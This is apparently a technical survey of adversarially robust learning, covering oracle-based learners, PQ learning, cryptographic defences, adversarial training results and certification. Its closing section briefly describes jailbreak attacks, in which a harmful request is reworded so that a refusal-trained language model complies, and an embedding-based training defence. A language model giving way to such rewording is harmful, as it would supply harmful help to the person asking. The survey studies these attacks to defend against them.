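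The number of examples doesn't have to depend on L. CycleRobust returns a classifier with no robust training errors, so it can replace RERM inside other learners. When Montasser and colleagues used it in their 2019 boosting method, the sample size depended only on the VC dimension d and the dual dimension d*. But the number of oracle calls rose to L times 2 to the power of roughly d²·d*². For d = d* = 3, the exponential factor alone is 2^81, or about 10^24. They asked whether a polynomial in d and d* could replace the exponential. Montasser showed in 2026 that it can, as a consequence of bagging RERM classifiers.

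The factor L is harder to remove. Suppose D produces only two inputs, A with label 0 and B with label 1, equally often. The adversary can turn A into any whole number from 0 to c − 1, and B into any whole number from c to 1,024. The learner knows everything except c, which lies between 1 and 1,024. It has to find c exactly, because a classifier that mislabels even one of these numbers has a robust error of at least 1/2.

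When the learner submits a classifier g with the example A, the oracle can return the lowest number that g labels 1 if that number is below c, and confirm g otherwise. The learner then finds out only whether c is above that number. The oracle's answers about B can reveal equally little. Each call at best halves the number of candidates for c, so the learner needs ten calls to be sure of c, however much training data it has.

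The lower bound of Montasser and colleagues, which uses thresholds in a similar way, implies that robust learning through a perfect attack oracle is possible for every U only if L is finite. When the learner knows U, a finite VC dimension is enough. Thresholds on the real line can therefore be learned robustly when U is known, but not for every U through the oracle alone. For classes in general, the proved lower bound on the number of oracle calls is only of order log log L, far below the upper bound.

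### Attackers that miss some errors

No practical attack finds every error. Montasser and colleagues therefore also considered a classifier already in use, whose owner can correct it after each successful attack. The attacker sees the current classifier and may change its methods at any time. Each successful attack reveals a misclassified input z, and the owner then obtains its true label. In the realizable case, at most L attacks succeed against an online learner, however skilled the attacker is. The bound doesn't limit when they occur, so an attacker can save one for an important moment.

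If the owner has to finish training before release, the guarantee covers only the attack procedure used in training, and a different attacker could succeed far more often. The learner runs the attacker against its classifier on new examples, updates the classifier after each successful attack, and releases the first version that survives enough attacks in a row. With L = 10, there are at most 11 versions. A version that fails on more than 5% of examples has less than a 0.08% chance of surviving 140 attacks in a row. The learner therefore needs at most 1,540 examples and attacks for a 99% chance that the released version fails on at most 5% of examples under the training attack.

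### Counterexamples as a teacher

The Littlestone dimension is high when an attacker can choose the least informative error. *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) assumes a more helpful opponent. The learner submits a classifier f and receives a random input from D, restricted to the inputs that f gets wrong. The learner aims for low ordinary error, and the model has no perturbation sets.

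Thresholds show how much this helps. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner's cut-off is too high. A random counterexample is equally likely to fall anywhere between the true cut-off and the learner's, so moving the learner's cut-off to that point halves the error on average. Twenty counterexamples reduce the average error to about one in a million, whereas reaching that error with random examples would take around a million of them.

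For any class of VC dimension d, Głuch and Urbanke proved that a number of counterexamples of order

(d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/ε)

is enough. PAC learning needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, so the dependence on 1/ε improves exponentially. The ninth power makes this mostly a theoretical gain, though. If constants are ignored and logarithms taken to base 2, the new expression is smaller only when ε is below about 4 × 10^−16. Głuch and Urbanke believe that the true number is of order d·log(1/ε), which would be about 20d instead of 1,000,000d for an error of one in a million.

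In the proof, the learner trains a second classifier on the first one's errors. On the order of d counterexamples are enough to find a classifier that is right on at least half of the region where the first is wrong. Using the second classifier in that region and the first elsewhere would halve the error. But the learner doesn't know where the region is, so it has to combine the classifiers by a vote and keep new members from making correct answers wrong. To get examples of those correct answers, it submits a classifier with its answers reversed in some region. Counterexamples from there are inputs that the original classifier gets right. The learner also caps the winning margin of each vote so that no wrong answer becomes too hard to overturn.

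Głuch and Urbanke connect this with an experiment by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, who trained networks on adversarial examples restricted to realistic images. These networks made fewer errors on ordinary test images than networks with standard training. The theorem may explain the improvement, although such attacks don't draw errors at random from D.

The theorem also implies a weak form of protection. When the learner trains against any attacker, then with probability at least 2/3 it either reaches error ε after few rounds or has shown the attacker some classifier whose errors the attacker could not sample correctly. If the task is too hard to learn from so few examples, the second must happen. The protection is weak because the attacker may still find some of that classifier's errors, and the learner doesn't know which of its classifiers has this property. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that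 their result gives no provable defence for real systems.

### Arbitrary inputs and the option to abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any test inputs, even ones unrelated to the training inputs. In return, the classifier may reject an input instead of labelling it, and the learner receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs before choosing the classifier.

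In PQ learning, the training inputs come from a distribution P and the test inputs from another distribution Q, which an adversary may choose. One unknown classifier f in H labels both. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. With high probability, two rates must both be at most ε:

- the probability that an input from Q is accepted and misclassified
- the probability that an input from P is rejected

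Rejections are measured on P, even though the classifier will be used on Q. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out that a low rejection rate on Q cannot be guaranteed in general, because P and Q can be completely different. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the classifier may reject every scan from it, but it must still answer nearly all scans like those it was trained on. The rejection rate on Q is at most ε plus the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, so it is at most ε when P = Q.

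An example shows why the learner needs the unlabelled test inputs. Suppose each classifier in H assigns 1 to a single input and 0 to all others, and P is uniform over a billion inputs. A thousand training examples will almost certainly all have the label 0. The adversary knows the input u with label 1 and always sends it. Without seeing the test inputs, the learner would have to reject nearly everything to be safe, because any new input could be u. If it sees a thousand copies of u, it can reject u alone. The batch of test inputs has to be large, because a single new input could equally well be u or an ordinary input.

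The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Find a classifier h in H that fits the training data.
2. Look for another classifier in H that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

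The true classifier f agrees with h on the training inputs, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the search stops, h therefore accepts and misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. Standard VC arguments extend this bound to new inputs from Q.

Rejectron also rejects few inputs from P. Any classifier that agrees with h on n training inputs disagrees with it on only about d/n of P, up to a logarithmic factor. Each repetition removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε repetitions. Rejectron therefore rejects at most about d/(εn) of P, which equals ε when ε is √(d/n). *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives the same order for both rates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both are about 1% when d = 10 and n = 100,000, compared with 0.01% for the error in PAC learning.

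To see why the rates can't be as low as d/n, suppose 100 rare kinds of input each have probability 1/1,000 under P, and Q is uniform over these 100 kinds. Every input has the label 0 except ten of the rare kinds, and the learner doesn't know which ten. A sample of 1,000 training examples misses about 37 of the 100 kinds, and on average 3.7 of those have the label 1. If the learner rejects all 37, its rejection rate on P is 3.7%. If it answers 0 on all of them, its error on Q is also 3.7%. Rejecting some and answering 0 on the rest divides the 3.7% between the two rates, so at least one of them stays above d/n, which is 1% here.

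The work just cited also studies an alternative in which each rejection carries a fixed penalty, so the learner minimises a single total. The learner can then reject an ambiguous input without determining whether it came from P or Q.

PQ learning needs no perturbation set, and its guarantee holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a version from the original PQ learning paper in which the adversary chooses the test inputs directly instead of drawing them independently from Q. But as Montasser and colleagues note, the classifier may reject most adversarial inputs. An attacker who alters a patient's scan can't easily cause a wrong diagnosis, but may be able to prevent any diagnosis. Robust learning doesn't allow this, because the classifier has to answer correctly on all of U(x).

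### From attacks to changing data

P and Q can also differ without an attacker, as when a hospital replaces its equipment or begins to treat different patients. Much of the current work on PQ learning is about this kind of distribution shift. For example, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a test of whether a shift is harmful, motivated mainly by Rejectron.

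Rejectron has to search H for a classifier that disagrees with h, which can take a very long time. Newer algorithms often avoid such a search by assuming more about the training inputs. The method in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) first learns a classifier from the labelled data and then uses unlabelled training and test inputs to decide which inputs to accept. It doesn't require any classifier in H to be perfect. If some classifier in H has error λ₁ on the training distribution and λ₂ on the test distribution, and the learned classifier has training error e, then the probability that a test input is accepted and misclassified is at most

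λ₂ + R(λ₁ + e) + ε,

where R is a parameter greater than 1. The guarantee applies if two polynomials, one never below the best classifier's output and one never above it, are very close together on average over the training inputs. Small training errors can become large ones here. If λ₁, λ₂, e and ε are all 1% and R is 10, the bound is 22%.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies PQ learning to a program that imitates an expert over a series of steps, such as a robot copying a demonstration, when the environment has changed since training. It runs Rejectron separately for each step, and the program stops at the first situation that the classifier for that step rejects. In the original environment, each classifier rejects with probability at most γ, so over 50 steps the program stops early with probability at most 50γ. To guarantee that this is at most 5%, γ has to be 0.1%. The number of examples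 needed for each step grows as 1/γ² times the logarithm of the number of strategies the program can choose from, and at this γ, 1/γ² is a million.

### Attackers with limited computing time

The adversary in the standard definition has unlimited computing time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, by Garg, Jha and colleagues, limits that time so that computational hardness protects the classifier instead of hindering the learner.

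The construction starts with any classifier that an attacker can fool by flipping a few bits, and adds a digital signature to each input. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently sign a new message. The new classifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns the original classifier's answer, and otherwise it reports tampering.

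An attacker who alters the input needs a valid signature for the altered version, and computing one takes too long. An attacker with unlimited time can find one by trying every possibility. The signatures are short, so replacing one takes only a few more flips, and this attacker succeeds at least as often as against the old classifier.

The classifier also needs the public key. In the construction, every input has its own pair of keys and includes the public one. An attacker could try to replace that key with one of its own, so the input stores the key in an error-correcting code. The attacker would then have to flip a constant fraction of the encoded key's bits to change the key. The defence therefore still requires a limit on the number of flips, because without one the attacker could replace the key and sign anything.

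Some classifiers, such as those that read traffic signs for a car, must always give an answer. For this case, Garg and colleagues built a separate task in which efficient attackers almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time.

They also proved a converse. If an efficient program can generate the data, and efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than unlimited ones, then an efficient program can also generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, although no efficient algorithm can find it. A defence of this kind therefore always depends on some problem being hard. It is also unavailable for some data. Earlier work by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody shows that when the parts of an input are independent of each other, efficient attackers can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of the parts.

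### Transferable attacks and two kinds of defence

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025, revised 2026) limits only the resources of the attacker and the defender. The attacker may send any input. The defender answers it and can also flag it as suspicious. Each side is a circuit whose size, the number of gates, measures how much it can compute. Both can draw labelled examples from D.

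A transferable attack is a single procedure that produces inputs without seeing the defender's model. Every defender up to a certain size answers many of these inputs wrongly and flags them about as often as natural inputs. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since the attacker could cause errors by sending strange inputs that nobody can label, or avoid extra flags by sending natural ones.

In an adversarial defence, the defender publishes a rule for flagging inputs and a model that is accurate on natural ones, but keeps some of the rule's random bits secret. The attacker studies the model and the public part of the rule before choosing inputs. Against every attacker up to a certain size, either the model answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

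An active defence also publishes a model and a rule, but the defender can do more computation after receiving the input, and its answer may differ from the published model's.

The requirement on flags is weaker than in PQ learning. A rule that flags 30% of natural inputs and 31% of an attacker's inputs could count as a defence, although it would help little in deciding which inputs to trust. On the other hand, the defender must commit to its model and rule before it sees any test inputs.

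In a transferable attack, the inputs must look natural to every defender and still be hard to answer. Gluch and colleagues give an example that uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. A natural input contains its label, 0 or 1, in both plain and encrypted form, so any learner can read off the plain label. The attacker encrypts one random bit, which is the true label, and writes another random bit where the plain label should be. The two bits differ half the time, and a defender that can't break the encryption can't detect the mismatch, so it can do no better than guess.

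In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved that classes of bounded VC dimension always have an adversarial defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. They also proved that any task with a transferable attack can be used to build a cryptographic tool.

### Either an attack or a defence

For classification, Gluch and colleagues proved that one side always wins if it has enough extra resources. Let S be a circuit size, and suppose that a circuit slightly smaller than √S can learn the task. Then at least one of the following exists:

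- a transferable attack of size about S that works against all defenders much smaller than √S
- an adversarial defence of size about S that works against all attackers much smaller than √S

If the weaker side has a million gates, the stronger side needs roughly a trillion. The 2024 paper had a third possibility, a watermark, which lets a model's owner prove that a copy is theirs, but the newer theorem doesn't need it.

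The proof sets up a game between all small attackers and all small defenders. The defender's score is the probability of a correct answer plus a measure of how well its flags separate the attacker's inputs from natural ones. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, each side has a best strategy, which may choose at random among many circuits. A known result shows that about s·log s circuits of size s are enough for a nearly optimal strategy. Combining them into one circuit gives a size of s² up to logarithmic factors, which explains the quadratic gap.

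If the best achievable score is low, the attacker's random strategy is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender publishes an ordinary learned model f and bases its flagging rule on its own random strategy, called the mixture. A secret coin toss decides whether the rule flags inputs that the mixture would flag or inputs on which the mixture and f give different answers.

Together, these checks cover every small attacker. If the mixture's flags separate the attack from natural inputs, the first check detects it. Otherwise, the high score means that the mixture answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly. If f gets many of them wrong, it disagrees with the mixture more often than it does on natural inputs, and the second check detects the attack.

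The proved guarantees are weak in absolute terms. With one choice of parameters, there is either a transferable attack or a defence. The attack causes an error rate of at least 10% while changing the flag rate by less than 1 percentage point. The defence, against each attacker, keeps the error rate below 25% or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points, a change so small that noticing it could take hundreds of millions of inputs. With another choice, the attack causes an error rate of at least 21%, but the defence only keeps the error rate below 54%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The theorem also covers only about half of all input lengths.

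### Computing after the input arrives

A generative task, such as summarization, can have several valid answers to one input. The proof for classification relies on the fact that if two labels differ, at least one is wrong. But two different summaries can both be valid, so the second check no longer reveals an error.

Gluch and colleagues showed that this is more than a gap in the proof. They constructed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the resource gap is slightly less than quadratic. The task uses a long computation that can only be done one step at a time. An input contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof.

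Natural inputs mostly come from the first few steps, because the number ℓ is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on. It exceeds 30 only about once in a billion inputs. A model that has stored a single later state can therefore give a valid answer to almost every natural input.

An attacker defeats any such model by using each of its answers as the next input. A valid answer to an input at step ℓ is the state √ℓ steps later, so after k rounds ℓ has reached about k²/4. If training had time for only S steps, the model can't produce states far beyond step S, so the attacker reaches an input it can't answer within roughly 2√S rounds. For S = 10^12, that is about two million rounds.

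A defender could easily flag this input because its ℓ is so high. To prevent that, half of the natural inputs are encrypted, and the attacker encrypts its own input too. The encryption is homomorphic, which means anyone can compute on the encrypted data without reading it. The model can therefore still answer, but the defender can't see ℓ.

An active defender handles the same input by continuing the computation from the state it receives. An attacker of size on the order of S can't reach a state much beyond step S, so about √S further steps are enough. For S = 10^12, this is about a million steps, plus the overhead of working with encrypted data. The active defence withstands attackers of size S, whereas a fixed model fails against attackers whose size is about √S times the computation needed to run the model once.

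There is no transferable attack either. An active defender can do its extra computation without any of the training, so it is fairly small, and no attacker of size S can fool it.

A second task gives a similar result for data instead of computing time. Every fixed model trained on K examples fails at this task, but an active defence succeeds by drawing about √K new examples after receiving the input.

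These theorems depend on limiting how much the published model computes per input. If the model could spend √S steps on each input, it could do everything the active defender does. The first theorem therefore shows that more computation per answer can add robustness that more training can't. Gluch and colleagues relate this to experiments by Zaremba and others (2025), in which reasoning models resisted many attacks better when they had more time to compute. They caution that their active defender runs a separate computation and doesn't use the trained model, so it doesn't directly represent a system that reasons for longer.

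No such separation exists for classification tasks. The defender can turn an active defence into an ordinary adversarial one by putting its extra computation into the flagging rule and flagging any input on which the active defence's answer differs from the model's.

Some of these results rely on cryptographic assumptions:

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Signed inputs that only unlimited attackers can exploit (Garg and colleagues) | One-way functions exist; for short signatures, they must be exponentially hard to invert |
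| Attack or defence for every learnable classification task (Gluch and colleagues) | None |
| Example of a transferable attack (Gluch and colleagues) | Secure public-key encryption |
| Active defence with more computing time (Gluch and colleagues) | Identity-based homomorphic encryption, computations that parallel processing can't shorten, and short proofs that can be updated after each step |
| Active defence with more data (Gluch and colleagues) | Identity-based homomorphic encryption, unforgeable signatures, and short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true |

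Identity-based encryption lets the attacker hold a key for some encrypted inputs but not others. The attacker needs the key to check the model's answers to the attacker's own encrypted inputs, because the model might be more accurate on encrypted inputs than on plain ones.

Gluch and colleagues leave open whether a larger resource gap, quadratic or some higher power, could guarantee an attack or a defence for every generative task. They also leave open whether a gap smaller than quadratic would be enough for classification.

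## How far do practical defences follow the model?

The best guarantees for robust learning rely on robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM). Adversarial training only approximates RERM, using an imperfect search for adversarial perturbations, a smooth loss and a single run of gradient descent.

Most of the evidence on these approximations comes from CIFAR-10, with an adversary that can change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack. An attack can miss a harmful alteration, so the reported figure may be higher than the true one.

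### When the search is too weak

The search that takes the least computation is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, against this attack in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The network learned to defeat the attack without becoming robust. By the end of training, it classified 94% of test pictures correctly under the one-step attack, but only 1.5% under a search with ten smaller steps and 0% under APGD, a stronger search. It classified only 75% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the one-step changes were making pictures easier for it to classify.

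An earlier version of the same network, saved during training, had a robust accuracy of 42% under APGD. Researchers call this kind of collapse catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a fast training method that otherwise performs well collapses in about half of its runs. With a guard that monitors training, none of four runs collapsed, and the average robust accuracy was 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The only method that did better in that comparison uses a multi-step search and needs several times as much computation.

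A fast method that works on one data set may also fail on another. *SORA* (2026) compared single-step methods without retuning them for each data set. On PathMNIST, a collection of small tissue images, the established method N-FGSM classified 74.9% of unaltered images correctly but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. The paper's new method reached 35.5% under the same attack.

### Defences that stronger attacks broke

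Some defences, such as preprocessing, don't retrain the network. Preprocessing defences transform each input before the network classifies it, to try to remove the adversary's changes. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) tested several of them with AutoAttack, a stronger attack than their inventors had used, and the defences' accuracy fell to 0%. Many such defences disrupt the gradients that an attack follows but leave most of the harmful inputs in place, so an attacker who finds those inputs another way still succeeds.

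*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that anyone who proposes a defence should test it with an adaptive attack. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is constrained only by the limits on allowed changes. This attacker matches the adversary in the definition of robust error, who knows the classifier f.

The paper also recommends combining attacks picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who uses whichever attack works on each picture reduces the accuracy to zero.

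The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to evaluate defences in the same way. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that in almost every case a large study with AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publication had claimed. No fixed set of attacks can be adapted to every defence, so the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it includes and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. Its figures are much more reliable than those from a single weak attack, but a better attack could still lower them.

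### A smooth loss in place of an error count

A low average worst-case loss implies a low robust error, because every wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69. But this guarantee is useful only if the average is well below 0.69, because at 0.69 or above it allows a robust error of 100%.

When the loss isn't that low, a search for the highest loss can miss errors. Robey and colleagues give an example, shown here with ten labels. For one alteration of a picture, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The answer is still correct, although the loss is 2.2. For another alteration, the correct label gets 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. A search for the highest loss returns the first alteration and misses the error. This can't happen with only two labels, because every wrong answer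 then has a loss at least as high as any correct one.

In the usual min-max objective, attacker and defender compete over the same loss, which makes it a zero-sum game. Robey and colleagues propose a non-zero-sum game in which the defender still minimises the loss but the attacker maximises the margin

f_j(z) − f_y(z),

where f_j(z) is the network's score for a wrong label j and f_y(z) its score for the correct label y. If the largest margin over all wrong labels and all z in U(x) is positive, that z fools the classifier. If it is negative, no alteration does. In the example, the margin is negative for the first alteration and positive for the second, so the attacker picks the right one. With ten labels, this takes nine searches per picture, one for each wrong label. On a deep network, each search is still approximate.

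The method works well as an attack. On nine leading networks, it came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, which uses more steps and restarts. It made less difference when used for training. The best saved version of a ResNet-18 trained with it had a robust accuracy of 44.3% under APGD, compared with 44.4% after standard adversarial training. The mismatch between loss and errors is therefore unlikely to be the main reason robust accuracy is low.

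A sufficiently low worst-case loss guarantees a low robust error even when the loss is smooth, so Robey and colleagues' further claim that the smooth loss voids all guarantees on robustness is too strong.

Minimising the loss can fail to minimise robust error, even with two labels and a perfect search. Suppose experts disagree about an input x, so its label is 1 half of the time and −1 the other half. The classifier computes a score s and answers with its sign, and the loss for label y is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). A classifier that gives the same answer throughout U(x) has a robust error of 50% on this input. If its answer varies within U(x), its robust error is 100%, because the adversary can find a wrong answer for either label.

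A constant score of 2 has an average worst-case loss of 1.13. A score that varies between −0.001 and 0.001 within U(x) has twice the robust error but a loss of only 0.694, close to the minimum of 0.693. This mismatch between loss and robust error arises with any convex loss that falls as the score for the correct label rises. Changing the attacker's goal doesn't help, because with two labels the alteration that gives the smallest margin also gives the largest loss.

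A loss is called calibrated if, for each input, minimising it also minimises the error. Common losses are calibrated for ordinary classification error. Robey and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error with linear classifiers, and a third against it.

### Robust overfitting

Practitioners who train a network by gradient descent have to decide when to stop. In ordinary deep learning, they usually train for as long as possible, because errors on new inputs rarely increase. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that long adversarial training can increase errors on new inputs that have been adversarially perturbed.

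Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust test error with a ten-step search for adversarial perturbations. After 100 passes through the data, they reduced the step size of gradient descent, as is usual. The robust test error soon fell to 43.2%, but then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the robust training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. It differs from the collapse in single-step training because the search remains effective and the decline is gradual.

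The same thing happened on other data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the robust error rose from 71.9% to 78.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, with changes of up to 4/255.

Stopping training early recovered the loss and made the standard method perform as well as TRADES, a newer variant whose training objective balances ordinary and robust accuracy. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, but its error was 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. So the newer method's apparent advantage came from stopping at the right time. Regularisation, data augmentation and smoother changes in step size did no better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled data could improve on it, but the results varied widely from one training pass to the next.

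The fully trained network has a lower robust training loss than the one stopped early, so it is closer to the RERM solution, yet it does worse on new images. Practitioners get their best single networks by stopping before they minimise the robust training loss. This is consistent with the theorems, which show that a single RERM classifier can do badly on new inputs. But the classes on which RERM provably fails are artificial, so they don't explain what happens in image networks.

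Later work offers several partial explanations:

- **Hard examples.** *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) ranked training pictures by how often networks got them wrong during training. On a set of 5,000 hard and 5,000 random pictures, robust test accuracy fell late in training. When the researchers removed the hard ones, it rose. Hard pictures made up at least half of this set, so their effect on the full data is probably smaller.
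- **The attacker's loss.** The networks that Robey and colleagues trained with the margin attack hardly overfitted. Between the best version and the last, accuracy under a ten-step search fell from 45.7% to 45.4%, compared with a fall from 46.7% to 39.9% for standard training. Under APGD, though, standard training lost only 1.7 points.
- **The size of the network.** Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that large networks can fit the training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new inputs, if the data are clean enough and the categories far enough apart for the adversary's budget. Their proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that gradient descent finds them.

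### Voting over trained networks

The learners with the best guarantees take a majority vote over RERM classifiers trained on different parts of the sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a similar vote over adversarially trained networks could improve robustness on new inputs or reduce robust overfitting.

In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had already tested a related idea on CIFAR-10. They combined three networks, one trained with the standard loss, one with TRADES and one with MART. The majority vote reached a robust accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 54.9% for the best single network. Choosing the three networks that worked best together from a pool of seven raised this to 59.8%.

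Adding up the networks' scores instead of counting votes gave only 51.9% accuracy. On the pictures altered to fool the sum, the TRADES and MART networks were each right about two thirds of the time, but the standard network was right on only 49%. Its large scores for wrong labels often outweighed the other two networks' scores. In a vote, each network counts equally, however confident it is.

A vote is also harder to attack, because a small change in the input usually doesn't change the vote count, which leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. Devvrit and colleagues designed new attacks to get around this. The strongest targets one network at a time, always choosing the least confident of those that still classify the input correctly. The 59.8% figure depends on how good these attacks are.

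Their experiment doesn't test bagging, since the three networks were trained with different losses but on the same data. According to Devvrit and colleagues, earlier work by Strauss and others did test bagging, but only against weak attacks. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) instead averages the predictions of networks with different starting weights. *Learning from Peers* (2025) trains each network with extra weight on pictures the others disagree on, which is closer to boosting.

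*Two is Better than One* (2025) comes closer to bagging. It divides the data into four parts, one shared and three separate, so that each small network uses half of the data, the same average share as in binomial bagging. But it uses this split only to prune a larger network in different ways, then trains the combined system on all the data. Any gain could therefore come from the pruning or the final training.

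Early stopping also violates a condition that the theorems need. In the proof for binomial bagging, a classifier can be wrong on an altered training input only if its subset omitted that example. Fully trained networks come closer to meeting this condition, even though each is less robust on its own, so a proper test would include votes over them.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained network. The best figure is now 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveyed the 98 networks that RobustBench lists for changes of up to 8/255. Those networks averaged 53.4%.

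| Network | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, full run (Rice and colleagues) | 48.6% | Ten-step search |
| The same, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | 56.8% | Ten-step search |
| Vote of three networks (Devvrit and colleagues) | 59.8% | Attacks designed for votes |
| Strongest network in the attack comparison of Robey and colleagues | 70.7% | AutoAttack |
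| Top of the leaderboard (Bunzel) | 75.3% | AutoAttack |

The leading network uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. For each internal feature, it computes the average and spread over the training data, then replaces values close to the average with the average itself. This blocks small variations that an adversary could exploit.

Much of the progress since 2018 seems to have come from larger networks and more data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a 2020 method that reaches 50.1% accuracy with a small network, and the guarded fast method of November 2026 reaches about the same with a network of similar size.

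In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of data. Their best network reached 74% robustness. Their formulas predict that robustness will rise slowly with further scaling and level off near 90%.

They then showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled this network and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some altered pictures no longer matched their original labels. The human study was small, but it suggests that changes of 8/255 are large enough to alter the correct answer for some CIFAR-10 pictures. If so, even a classifier that sees as people do would have a robust error of roughly 10% under the constant-in-the-ball definition.

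Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures, which the robust error doesn't measure separately. The leading robust network gets 93.6% of them right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Bunzel compared the robust networks in his survey with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

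### Certificates for single predictions

Attacks can only show that a classifier is vulnerable, whereas a certified defence proves that no allowed change to a given input can alter the answer. Rice and colleagues list several ways to do this. Exact solvers can settle the question for small networks. Faster methods compute limits on how far each value inside the network can move, and certify the input if even the most extreme values leave the answer unchanged, but they may fail to certify a robust input. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that provable defences have historically been hard to scale to large networks and data sets such as ImageNet.

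Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets this label with probability p, and p is above 1/2, the answer stays the same for every change with a straight-line length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p.

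Suppose σ = 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the predicted label. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 99.3%, and the certificate covers changes of length up to 0.62. But an adversary that can change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8/255 can make a change of length 1.74. The certificate covers all such changes only up to about 2.8/255 per value.

Robust learning guarantees limit how often a classifier fails on average over the distribution D, but they give no assurance about any one patient's scan. A certificate does cover an individual scan, but it guarantees only that small perturbations of the scan won't change the classifier's answer, which may still be wrong.

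Certificates and labelled test data together put a lower bound on a classifier's average robust accuracy. If a classifier is both correct and certified on 60% of 10,000 new test pictures, then by Hoeffding's inequality its robust accuracy over D is at least 58.5% with 99% confidence, apart from the small chance of error in the certificates. This calculation doesn't involve the VC dimension or how the network was trained, but it evaluates only one finished classifier, whereas a learning theorem gives in advance an amount of data that is enough to produce a good one.

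### Language models

Researchers have agreed on standard perturbation sets for images, but not for language models. In a jailbreak attack, someone rewrites a harmful request, or adds text to it, so that a model trained to refuse will comply. The attacker can use any wording, so it is unclear what U(x) should contain. An error is also harder to define, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful.

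Adversarial training on jailbreak prompts is slow because finding the prompts requires searching through combinations of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. For each harmful request, it uses gradients to find small changes to the embeddings that make a harmful reply more likely, then trains the model to prefer a safe reply to the altered embeddings. A second part of the loss rewards good answers to ordinary requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse those too.

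The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any text. They also have the same length as the original request, whereas many attacks add tokens. The set of alterations used in training therefore doesn't contain the attacks that the model will face, and a low robust error on that set doesn't directly imply anything about the model's error on those attacks.

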